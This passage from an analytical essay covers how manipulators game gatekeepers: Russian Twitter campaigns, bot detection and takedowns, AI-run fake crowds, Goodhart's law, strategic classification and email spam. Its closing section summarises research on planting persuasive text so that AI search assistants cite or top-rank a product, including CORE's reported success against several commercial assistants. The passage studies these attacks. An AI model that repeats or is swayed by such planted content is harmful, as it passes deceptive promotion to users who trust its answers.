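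Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers, before and after, on eight policy issues, ideology, how far apart they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were, and whom they voted for. People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not shift measurably more on any of these. For votes, the estimated effect was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78.

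That interval rules out a large effect in this sample but not a small one, and Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. Clinton would also have needed to win other states with wider margins. The estimates are also weak because most of the exposure behind them came from about 15 keen Republicans, 1 per cent of the 1,496 people in the sample. Eady and colleagues warn that the result could have differed if the posts had reached other people, and that an observational study can't establish cause.

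The study also covered only Twitter and left out images and videos. It didn't measure the effects of Facebook or Instagram, or of Russia's theft and release of Democratic emails. Because it compared users with one another, it couldn't detect an effect on the whole country. If the discovery of the campaign made Americans in general trust elections less, respondents who never saw a Russian tweet would have changed too. Schroeder and colleagues cite the same results and add that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, so finding no change in votes doesn't prove that it failed. They think some operators may even welcome exposure. These objections leave plenty of room for other effects, but the direct evidence still counts against the idea that the tweets changed many minds.

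### Finding bots, then finding networks

Early bots were easy to spot because they had empty profiles and repeated themselves. Researchers trained software on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, using features such as account age, follower count and posting times. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports the results of running such a classifier on a sample of 100 Twitter accounts. The accounts it scored as most bot-like still had names such as Richard37226643, almost no followers and unfilled profiles. It gave 16 of the 100 a better-than-even chance of being bots. The sample was unlabelled, so the classifier's accuracy on it is unknown, and the account of a new, shy or forgetful person can look much the same. The paper advises platforms that judge accounts by what they write to make sure their software also works on behaviour alone, because language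 models are making the writing less informative.

Operators can pay people to run some of the accounts, which makes judging accounts one at a time less useful. Researchers therefore started to look for coordination, such as groups of accounts that post the same link within seconds of each other. Coordination is a better signal because the accounts have to look unconnected to each other as well as individually human. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes this shift and an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against bots run by a language model.

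Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make coordination easier to hide by giving each account its own slang and irregular posting times. Real movements can also look coordinated, since people at a protest share the same link at the same moment. A platform that lowers its threshold to catch careful bots will therefore remove more protesters. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) adds that analyses of whole campaigns often come too late to stop them and may not apply to the next campaign's tactics.

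### Takedowns

Once a platform finds a network, it usually removes the accounts. In August 2019 Twitter identified 936 accounts in a Chinese state-backed operation against Hong Kong's protesters and suspended about 200,000 more. In 2020 it disclosed another China-linked operation, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 others to amplify them. In August 2026 X announced a suspected Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted on American AI and energy policy, on topics such as data centres and electricity bills. X did not say what the others were doing.

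Takedowns raise an operator's costs, but accounts this cheap are easy to replace. Graphika believes one of the accounts it found in October 2026 replaced one that the platform had removed. Both belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese campaign that Meta has attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Takedowns can be more effective when they happen quickly. When Chinese operators attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in autumn 2025, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, by the operators' own count. OpenAI found what was left of the campaign, including a YouTube channel whose most-viewed video had four views.

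Most fake crowds that researchers have measured attracted little attention. In October 2022 Twitter released posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta (2026) recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that 84 per cent of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. She helped analyse the data at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which also found a few Iranian accounts on Reddit, whose comments AI assistants now read. These figures leave out any network that Twitter failed to detect.

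### Fewer people watching

The 2022 analysis was possible because Twitter shared the tweets. DiResta writes that platforms used to share such data often, and that her institute published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. The data let outsiders check whether a network had reached anyone and whether the evidence supported the platform's claim about who ran it. Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the midterm data. According to DiResta, the takedown X announced in August 2026 was its first public one in years. She has a stake in the dispute because she was a target of the politicians who called this research censorship, but outsiders can plainly learn less from a bare total of 200,000 accounts than from the tweets.

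X also ended free access to its data in 2023. Musk argued that scammers and "opinion manipulators" were using the free access to run bots. This was plausible, because programs could publish posts through the same connection that researchers used to download them. But the new prices shut out many researchers, while manipulators could still log in to thousands of accounts through the ordinary website. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists which posts were spreading on Facebook.

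X moved towards labels that readers could judge for themselves, with mixed results. The blue tick once meant that Twitter had checked a prominent person's identity, but it came to mean much less from late 2022, when anyone could buy one with a subscription. In November 2025 X began to show the country where an account was based. The Cambridge researchers favour such labels, but many of the vendors they studied already sell ways around them. A country label will expose careless operators, but it may also make accounts that get around it look more authentic.

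X's other answer was Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The software works out each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, discounts approval that comes from shared views, and publishes the note if enough approval remains. A manipulator who buys a thousand accounts that all vote alike therefore gains little without first giving them a convincing history of disagreement.

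Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut a post's reposts by about 46 per cent after it appeared. The cut was only 11 or 12 per cent over the post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before then. Notes are also aimed at misleading claims, so raters have nothing to correct when a fake crowd promotes a true story or an opinion.

The European Union turned some of these choices into legal duties. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce certain risks, including manipulation through fake or automated accounts. They must also let qualified researchers study public data, and can be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for a breach. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. It found that the paid tick misled users about who was behind an account, that X's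 advertising archive was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers. The decision did not assess how well X removes fake accounts.

In the United States, policy moved the other way. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes like X's, and would use automated removal mainly for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. Meta kept its rules against fake accounts and reported removing several covert networks that spring. The government also dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. Between 2016 and 2026 the platforms got better at detecting fake crowds, but outsiders lost much of their ability to check for themselves.

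### Accounts that language models run

Language models have made it almost free to write a fake crowd's conversation. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a network of at least 686 accounts that used AI to try to influence the 2024 American election and published more than 130,000 posts, about 190 each. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm that used AI, and seized two of its domain names. Operators don't need a commercial AI service. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) ran small models on ordinary computers and found that they stuck to their assigned personalities very consistently, which could also make them easier to detect.

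Schroeder and colleagues warn of a further step, the "swarm". Its accounts would remember their own histories, pursue a common goal in different voices, adjust to what gets a response, work across platforms and need hardly any supervision. An operator could try thousands of versions of a message and keep the most effective. This was mostly a forecast when they wrote, and one 2026 test suggested it was still some way off. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's assessment that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat earlier ones on simulated campaigns but needed substantial human direction for most steps and was poor at managing networks of personas. Models have improved quickly since then, so the test may already understate what they can do.

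The AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have caught mostly reached few people. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that posed as ordinary people on X. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated their spread at 1 on a six-point scale. OpenAI builds data centres and was itself a target, so it had reason to present the critics as foreign. That makes its finding that they had little effect more credible.

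But OpenAI can see only the operators who use its products. The Chinese official whose account it banned in February 2026 described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which also used Chinese models running on its own machines. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Refusals and bans by one company may push careful operators towards models that nobody monitors, so that published reports mostly describe the careless ones.

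Some operators now invent institutions and journalists instead of crowds. One campaign placed articles on African news sites under the byline "Manuel Godsin", and OpenAI rated it at the low end of 4 on the same six-point scale. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of them, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

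A Russian operation exposed at the same time set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by these recruits. Software that looks for fake accounts can find little in such a case, because the researchers and the readers who share their work are real people.

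## What the four histories have in common

The four histories suggest five generalisations about manipulators and the gatekeepers they deal with. None fits every case, and the last mostly fails.

| Generalisation | Wire services | Broadcasting | Search engines | Social feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators fake the trusted signal that is cheapest to fake | Fits: stationery in 1864, an emailed release in 2000 | Partly: publicity films imitated reporting, but payola bought the chooser | Fits: words, then links, then other sites' reputations | Fits: likes and accounts |
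| Strong responses follow a scandal or a financial loss, often years late | Partly: they followed a loss, but within days | Fits: quiz-show hearings led to the 1960 law | Partly: some defences needed no scandal | Partly: efforts grew after 2016, then weakened |
| Closing one route causes displacement | Partly: one hacker, by the SEC's account | Fits: payments moved to promoters and station owners | Fits: repeatedly | Fits: foreign phone numbers, replacement accounts |
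| Defences also hurt honest sources | Partly: the army shut innocent firms, but call-backs cost little | Partly: honest disc jockeys lost their choice of records | Fits: new and small sites | Fits: researchers, people with bare profiles |
| Rules come from the previous medium | Misfit | Fits: postal law | Misfit, apart from a resemblance | Misfit |

A signal is worth faking only if the gatekeeper gives it weight, so the cheapest signal is not always the best one to fake. At the prices quoted earlier, a comment cost 50 times as much as a like, but Twitter's published weights counted a reply only 27 times as heavily, so likes bought nearly twice as much influence for the same money. This comparison is crude, because Twitter applied its weights to predicted reactions and not to raw counts, but it suggests that manipulators should compare signals by price per unit of influence. Language models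 now write comments for almost nothing, so replies are probably the better buy.

Payola is a real exception, because it deceived the listeners and not the disc jockey who chose the record.

Gatekeepers seem to respond faster when manipulation harms them too. Internet Wire, which depended on editors' trust, promised tighter checks within days of the Emulex hoax. Radio stations lost no audience over payola because listeners didn't know about it, and Congress didn't act until 44 years after music publishers first organised to stop it. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft adopted "nofollow" in 2005 without a scandal to prompt them, presumably because comment spam was spoiling their own search results.

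The evidence for displacement is biased, because manipulators who switch methods may get caught again, while those who give up go unrecorded. The only example from the wire services is Oleksandr Ieremenko, whom the SEC accuses of moving from the newswires to the SEC's own filing system. The evidence is strongest for search, where manipulators switched methods after almost every change Google made.

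Only broadcasting has a clear case of a rule copied from another medium. Google's labels for paid links resemble the payola law, but there is no evidence that Google took the idea from it. The European Union wrote new laws for platforms. Meta copied Community Notes from X, but X is a competitor in the same medium. Perhaps legislators borrow old rules and companies improvise, but one clear case isn't enough to establish that.

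### When manipulation pays

Most of these patterns make sense if manipulators respond to costs and rewards. An attempt pays when

sV > c + qL

where s is the chance of getting through, V is what success is worth, c is the cost of trying, q is the chance of punishment and L is the size of the penalty.

The Emulex hoax provides numbers for most of this. Mark Jakob gained about $240,000 from his trades and escaped a paper loss of $97,000, so V was about $337,000. The email cost him almost nothing. The courts ordered him to pay a total of about $456,000. If he was certain the release would get through, the financial penalty alone should have deterred him only if he thought his chance of getting caught was above 74 per cent (337 divided by 456). Without the 44 months in prison, the scheme would have been a reasonable gamble for anyone who thought he was even moderately likely to get away with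 it.

Each defence in the four histories works on one or two of the five terms.

| Defence | Term it changes | How manipulators got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the sender before publishing | Lowers s | Persuading the night shift that someone had already checked; stealing log-ins |
| Discounting a signal, as with "nofollow" | Lowers s | Placing links inside real articles |
| Requiring identification to buy a SIM card | Raises c | Buying foreign numbers |
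| Announcing who paid | Lowers V | Keeping the payment secret |
| Correcting quickly, as with a trading halt or a Community Note | Lowers V | Profiting within minutes, before the correction |
| Searching trading records, or giving researchers platform data | Raises q | Trading less often, or staying on platforms that share nothing |
| Fines, prison, demotion in search results | Raises L | Working from a country that won't extradite; using a site with nothing to lose |

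Because q and L multiply, a heavy penalty does little if nobody enforces it. Under the 1960 payola law, offenders could get a year in prison, but prosecutors had to find a payment that both sides were hiding. For video news releases, both q and L were low. Regulators penalised three of the 152 uses that campaigners had documented, so q was about 2 per cent, and L was usually $4,000. For operators abroad, qL may be close to zero. Google deliberately reduced L when it softened Penguin in 2016.

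When the cost per attempt (c) is tiny, manipulation can be profitable even if the success rate (s) is tiny. An X account costs about ten cents to verify. If there is no risk of punishment and other costs are negligible, buying accounts is profitable as long as one in 10,000 brings in more than $1,000.

The inequality also explains why displacement is common but not inevitable. Suppose a manipulator expects to make $50 by buying links or $30 by renting space on a reputable site, and to lose $10 on a link farm. If the search engine makes buying links worthless, he rents space and is $20 worse off. He stops only when no route makes money. Somebody promoting a less profitable product might have made $15 from links and nothing from rented space, so he would stop as soon as links became worthless. A defence therefore tends to remove the least profitable manipulators first and leave those who stand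 to make the most.

The model works badly when the person who pays for the manipulation is not the person who carries it out. A contractor running fake accounts for a government may earn his fee by reporting how many posts he published, whether or not anyone read them, so for him V is the contract. That may be why campaigns with almost no audience keep going, though their sponsors may instead be overestimating s.

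### Why most alarms are false

Calling a company to confirm a press release produces hardly any false positives, because the company usually knows whether it wrote the release. Platforms can't call everyone who posts, so they rely on software that flags whatever resembles past manipulation. When manipulation is rare, many of the posts this software flags are legitimate.

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of honest items. Among 100,000 items, 100 are manipulative and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of items that are manipulative, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

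pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching every manipulative item would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, which would still be only 100 of 1,099, or 9 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half.

Ignoring p is the base-rate fallacy. It's easy to commit because "95 per cent accurate" sounds as though 95 per cent of the flags should be right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through the same mistake for software that detects AI-written essays. If the software flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human-written ones, and 1 per cent of all the essays are AI-written, then only about 16 per cent of the flagged essays are AI-written. If half of all the essays are AI-written, the figure is 95 per cent.

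In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer security researcher Stefan Axelsson imagines a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves ten records. Even if a detector missed nothing and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, just two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people stop believing an alarm well before half its warnings are false. A moderator who has to open eleven or twelve posts to find one fake faces a much higher share of false alarms.

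A gatekeeper can improve the odds by searching where manipulation is common. If 1 item in 10 is manipulative, as might be true of some product reviews, 91 per cent of the items flagged by the same detector, which catches 95 per cent of manipulation and has a 1 per cent false positive rate, are manipulative. The gatekeeper can also pass flagged items to a second test. Even if only 1 item in 1,000 is manipulative, about 90 per cent of the items flagged twice are manipulative, provided the second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first test's. Errors are seldom that independent, though. Both tests are likely to mistake a new user with an empty profile and a meaningless name for a bot.

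The gatekeeper can instead flag only the most blatant cases, which spares honest sources but raises s for anyone slightly more careful. It can also reduce the penalty, which does less harm to people flagged wrongly but lowers L for those flagged rightly.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a regular pattern in economic data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Several central banks had noticed that some measure of money tracked inflation and made that measure a target, after which the relationship usually broke down. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Goodhart credits the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 work by Strathern. The social scientist Donald Campbell had similarly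 argued that people corrupt social statistics more as more decisions depend on them.

A measure can fail without any cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, and only the adversarial one needs someone whose aims differ from the gatekeeper's, such as the owner of a link farm. In the regressional mechanism, a high score is partly luck, so even on an honest web the top page is probably somewhat worse than its score implies. In the extremal one, a measure that works in its usual range fails outside it. A page that uses the word "ringtones" five times is probably about ringtones, but that reasoning fails for a page that uses it 500 times. In the causal one, the gatekeeper's own actions change the measure. A feed that promotes posts with many likes gives them more viewers, who add more likes, so the count partly measures the promotion.

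The damage can be mild or ruinous, depending on how large the errors can get. Suppose a search engine's score equals a page's true quality, from 0 to 100, plus an error. If no error exceeds 10 points, any page that scores 100 has a quality of at least 90. Now suppose that 1 page in 1,000 can add 400 points with a link farm. Every page that scores above 110 must then have used a link farm, whatever its quality, and an engine that shows only the highest scores will show only those pages.

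El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a general version of this. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long tail, pushing the measure further can be useless for the real goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality and found that a connection between the two doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare. These results are an argument for capping what any single signal can contribute, as a search engine does when it stops giving credit for repeated words, because a cap cuts off the tail.

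### Filters that expect to be fooled

A filter's designer can try to adapt before manipulators do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter is a standard type called naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word. "Free" might raise a message's spam score, and a word common in ordinary mail lowers it. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the filter's threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. This is the earlier inequality with s = 1 and no punishment.

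The filter responds by estimating, for each message that looks innocent, how likely it is that a spammer altered another message to produce it. The method makes the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and rewards, that the spammer knows the filter in detail but believes it is an ordinary one, and that nobody has tampered with the filter's training messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tested it on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages. These figures come from the version with the lowest penalty for blocking genuine mail.

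| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Swaps up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

Adding twenty harmless words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter also blocked two genuine messages, while the adapted filter blocked none. A competent spammer would have disguised his message, so the adapted filter could treat an undisguised message that looked a bit like spam as probably genuine.

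The gains look less secure over many rounds. When both sides kept adapting, the contest never settled. Spammers added words that currently looked innocent, the filter learned to distrust those words, the spammers dropped them, and the words looked innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues did prove that a stable outcome exists and can be computed efficiently if each change is either impossible or as hard as every other possible change. They left the general case open.

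In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer a filter. Such attackers are closer to search engine optimisation consultants, who infer Google's criteria from its rankings.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a gatekeeper that first publishes its rule. The people it judges then change themselves to satisfy the rule if acceptance is worth the effort and expense. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

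Suppose a school wants children from homes that would have at least 100 books anyway. A book costs $10, and a place is worth $500 to every family. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, since 50 would cost the full $500. So the school requires 149 books. A family with 100 buys 49 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 50 and doesn't buy them. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, even though the rule is public and families buy books to meet it.

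Hardt and colleagues proved that something like this works whenever costs are "separable", meaning roughly that each state is assigned a number and the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between their numbers. An efficient method can then learn a nearly optimal rule from a modest number of examples. For costs in general, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also ran their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

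Separability is a demanding condition. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under separability, moving between any two states is free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. A website with good articles and few links can't become one with poor articles and many links for free, and the reverse isn't free either. The school example also assumes that every family values a place at $500. A family with no books that valued a place at $2,000 could buy its way in.

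The families with 100 books did nothing wrong, but each had to spend $490. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to deserving people of getting the right result. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, this burden rises when a gatekeeper accounts for gaming with a rule that is more accurate than the one it would use if nobody gamed. The burden can also fall harder on disadvantaged groups, for whom meeting the higher bar costs more. Hardt and colleagues' solution has the most accuracy and the most burden, and Milli and colleagues suggest that gatekeepers should usually choose a rule between that one and the one they would use if nobody gamed.

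Both lines of work leave out punishment and displacement, so they describe only part of what happened in the four histories. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) extends the theory to AI by modeling publishers who rewrite their pages so that question-answering systems will credit them.

### Why email filtering did better

Most people see little email spam, even though anyone can send a message to any address for almost nothing and manipulators have been doing so for decades. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99 per cent of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. The 99.9 per cent figure is Google's own, and a company can't easily count spam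 that its filter missed and nobody reported. But if it is roughly right, and Kaspersky's share applies to Gmail, about 1 message in 1,200 that reaches a Gmail inbox is spam.

The base rate explains much of this. When 45 per cent of messages are spam, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them with 1 per cent false positives is right about 99 times in every 100 messages it flags. For the rare manipulation in the earlier example, the same detector was right 9 times in 100. Recipients can also recognize unwanted mail and report it with a click, which radio listeners could not do with payola, so filters get a constant supply of fresh, mostly correct examples.

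The incentives also favoured defence. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about $100 for every dollar that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. Companies could therefore sensibly spend far more on stopping spam than spammers could spend on sending it. Email providers also put pressure on one another. According to *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, a provider that lets spammers use its accounts risks having other providers treat all its mail as spam. The websites that sold links to J.C. Penney faced no comparable threat.

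Email providers also made the sender's identity harder to fake, as the newswires had tried to do by telephone. Google began to require some form of authentication, which lets the receiving system check that a message comes from the domain it names. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make it easy to unsubscribe. Gmail has been enforcing its rules more strictly since November 2025, including by permanently rejecting mail that breaks them, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

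Filtering also causes problems for honest senders. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* acknowledges that retailers, nonprofit organisations and political groups of every persuasion question the company about its filters. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* describes a failure in January 2026, when many users noticed how heavily they depend on the filters.

Filtering did not make spammers stop either. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of spam makes each message almost worthless, because a spammer must send 1,000 times as many to reach the same number of people. Many do, since sending a message costs almost nothing, which is why nearly half of all email is still spam.

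An email filter also has an easier job than a search engine, because it only has to keep bad messages out, not pick the ten best. Each mistake usually reaches a single inbox, whereas a forged release that fooled Bloomberg reached the whole market. So V is small for an ordinary spam message, but much larger when a fraudster poses as a supplier or a chief executive and asks an employee to transfer money. Email defences have done badly against this kind of fraud, known as business email compromise. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, more than for any other crime on its list except investment fraud. Some of these messages come from real accounts that the fraudster has broken into, so they pass every check on the sender's identity, just as a stolen log-in would have passed at Business Wire.

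## AI assistants: planting text on the pages they read

An AI assistant that searches the web has to pick a few good pages out of millions, as a search engine does, and then write an answer from them. A manipulator can reach the assistant's users by publishing a page or adding a sentence to someone else's. The text only has to look worth repeating. It doesn't need to contain a hidden command to the model, which is a different kind of attack.

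### From question to answer

Suppose a driver asks an assistant for an alternative to AAA, the American motoring club. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ten AI search products and found that most of them search with queries the model writes rather than the driver's own words. The search returns a list of results, usually with a short extract (a snippet) from each page, and the product's software passes only the most relevant results to the model. Outside text can influence the outcome at every step.

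| Step | What a manipulator can do |
|---|---|
| The model writes search queries | Guess the queries and publish a page that matches them |
| The search engine returns results | Push a page up the rankings, or add text to a page that already ranks well |
| Software keeps the best results | Make the text resemble a direct answer to the question |
| The model writes the answer | Supply confident claims, figures or reviews for the model to repeat |

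A planted claim has to get through both the search and the writing. If r is the share of questions for which the search returns the planted text, and u is the share of those in which the answer repeats the claim, the manipulator's overall chance of success is

s = r × u

If an assistant retrieves the planted page for 60 per cent of the people who ask (r) and repeats its claim in 50 per cent of those cases (u), the claim reaches 30 per cent of the people who ask. In many experiments, researchers give the text directly to the model, which in effect sets r to 100 per cent. Their success rates measure how easily the text sways the model, and the same method would work less often on the web.

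### Generative engine optimisation

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO) in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). They rewrote web pages in several styles and measured how prominently each page appeared in AI-written answers. Adding citations, quotations or statistics made a page considerably more visible.

Some of this is good advice, since a page with real figures and named sources usually deserves more attention than one without. But a program that adds statistics to a page may not have any real ones to add. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five rewriting methods on products from 80 invented brands. Checking software flagged 86 of the 400 resulting descriptions for numbers that the product's specifications contradicted or didn't support, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics.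 A precise figure used to be a fair sign that the writer had looked something up, but a language model can now produce one without any research.

### Old spam and new spam

The tricks that once fooled search engines do badly against assistants. Chen and colleagues collected web pages that had reached Google's results through five older techniques, including keyword stuffing, link farms and cloaking, which shows a search engine one page and visitors another. They took 200 examples of each technique and ran the matching queries three times on each of nine AI search products. The products kept the spam pages out of their answers 99.78 per cent of the time. Most of the pages never appeared in the results the products fetched. ChatGPT cited none of them, and for three-quarters of the queries it didn't search at all.

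The figure probably overstates how well the assistants spot spam. The pages came from anywhere in Google's first 50 results, so an assistant that fetches only the top few would never fetch many of them, even if it couldn't detect spam. The products also ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini.

Chen and colleagues then set up 450 websites to test seven techniques aimed at AI search. Two techniques doubled the success rate over a baseline. One divided the page's text into segments. The other filled the page with queries the assistant was likely to write, which is keyword stuffing aimed at a machine's searches instead of a person's.

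### How far rewriting moves a product

Planted text can change how a model ranks products when the model already has that text in front of it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, gave four models lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote the product at the bottom. Without added text, it never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order they received. The researchers' program, CORE, added a passage to the product's description, checked the resulting ranking, and revised the passage until the product rose. Some passages imitated a shopper's reasoning and others a satisfied customer's review. With the best version for each model, the bottom product came first in 80.3 per cent of trials.

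A seller who publishes such a review deceives readers about its source, so this is manipulation even if every statement about the product is true.

Gains look much smaller when researchers test every method in the same way. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on 729 products and other items, with four language models doing the ranking. (Aggarwal and colleagues had used almost the same name for an unrelated set of test queries.) They measured the gain as

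(old rank − new rank) / (L − 1)

where L is the length of the list, so that moving from last to first scores 1 and staying put scores 0. To stop the starting order from affecting the result, they shuffled each list ten times and took the item's median rank.

| Method | What it needs | Average gain | Items moved into first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that tries additions on the ranking model and refines the best | Permission to query the model | 0.179 | 24% |
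| Rewrite that combines several persuasive styles | Any language model | 0.125 | 22% |
| Best strings of text computed from the ranking model's internal parameters | The model's parameters | 0.031 | 10% |

The best gain is worth about 1.6 places on a list of ten. The bottom row should worry defenders most, because it means keeping a model's parameters secret protects very little. A shopkeeper with an ordinary chatbot subscription could do better than an expert with full access to the model. The experts' strings had to work with a ranking prompt they hadn't seen, though, and someone who knew that prompt might do better.

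Nimase and colleagues also scored one method's texts twice, once with the evaluation program that came with the method and once with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 with the method's program to 0.05 with theirs. Differences in success rates between papers may therefore reflect the set-up more than the method.

Kong and colleagues moved the test onto the live web. They published six versions of each invented product, one original and five rewritten, with the same specifications and almost the same price. Then they gave three assistants the pages' addresses and asked for a ranking. A random ranking would put each version first about 17 per cent of the time. The version rewritten by CORE came first 76.3 per cent of the time on ChatGPT, running GPT-6, 67.5 per cent on Grok and 66.3 per cent on Gemini 3.6. Reversing the order of the links raised CORE's rate on ChatGPT from 73.8 to 93.8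 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly rather than as web pages, usually ranked the same version last and most often ranked the plain original first. The version's average position was 5.56 out of six. So not every model ranks this kind of text highly, and a developer may be able to train the preference away. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because its program had used feedback from ChatGPT's live rankings.

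The researchers have an interest in the method's success. Their laboratory's page at the University of Illinois describes a commercial GEO platform built from its work, and a startup partner hosted the test pages. But they also published the Claude result, which was unfavorable to the method.

Planted text can also push a competitor down in search engines that run on language models. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) called this a stark difference from ordinary search, where they knew of no clear way to do it.

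### The search stage gets in the way

These tests all skip r because they give the assistant the page or its address. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system over 171,003 web pages to find out what happens when the assistant has to search for pages. They chose pages that had already reached the answer-writing model, rewrote each in ten ways and ran the same questions again.

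| What they rewrote | In the top 20 search results | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 50% |
| Body text only | 53% | 47% |
| Title, summary, headings and other labels only | 71% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 48% |

Rewriting the body text made pages harder to find. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", which hardly anyone searches for. Pages fell partly because the test began with ones that were already doing well, and almost any change to those is likely to hurt some of them. The search also matched words, and with a system that compares meanings, the share of rewritten pages in the top 20 fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

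Better titles and headings helped pages get found, as SEO consultants have long advised. A method that treated each stage separately raised the citation rate from 50 to 58 per cent, a respectable gain but a much smaller effect than moving the bottom product to first place 80 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues also cite *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that a page's position in the search results affects its visibility in the answer far more than its style does.

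That gives a manipulator a good reason to stop polishing his own page and look for one that already ranks.

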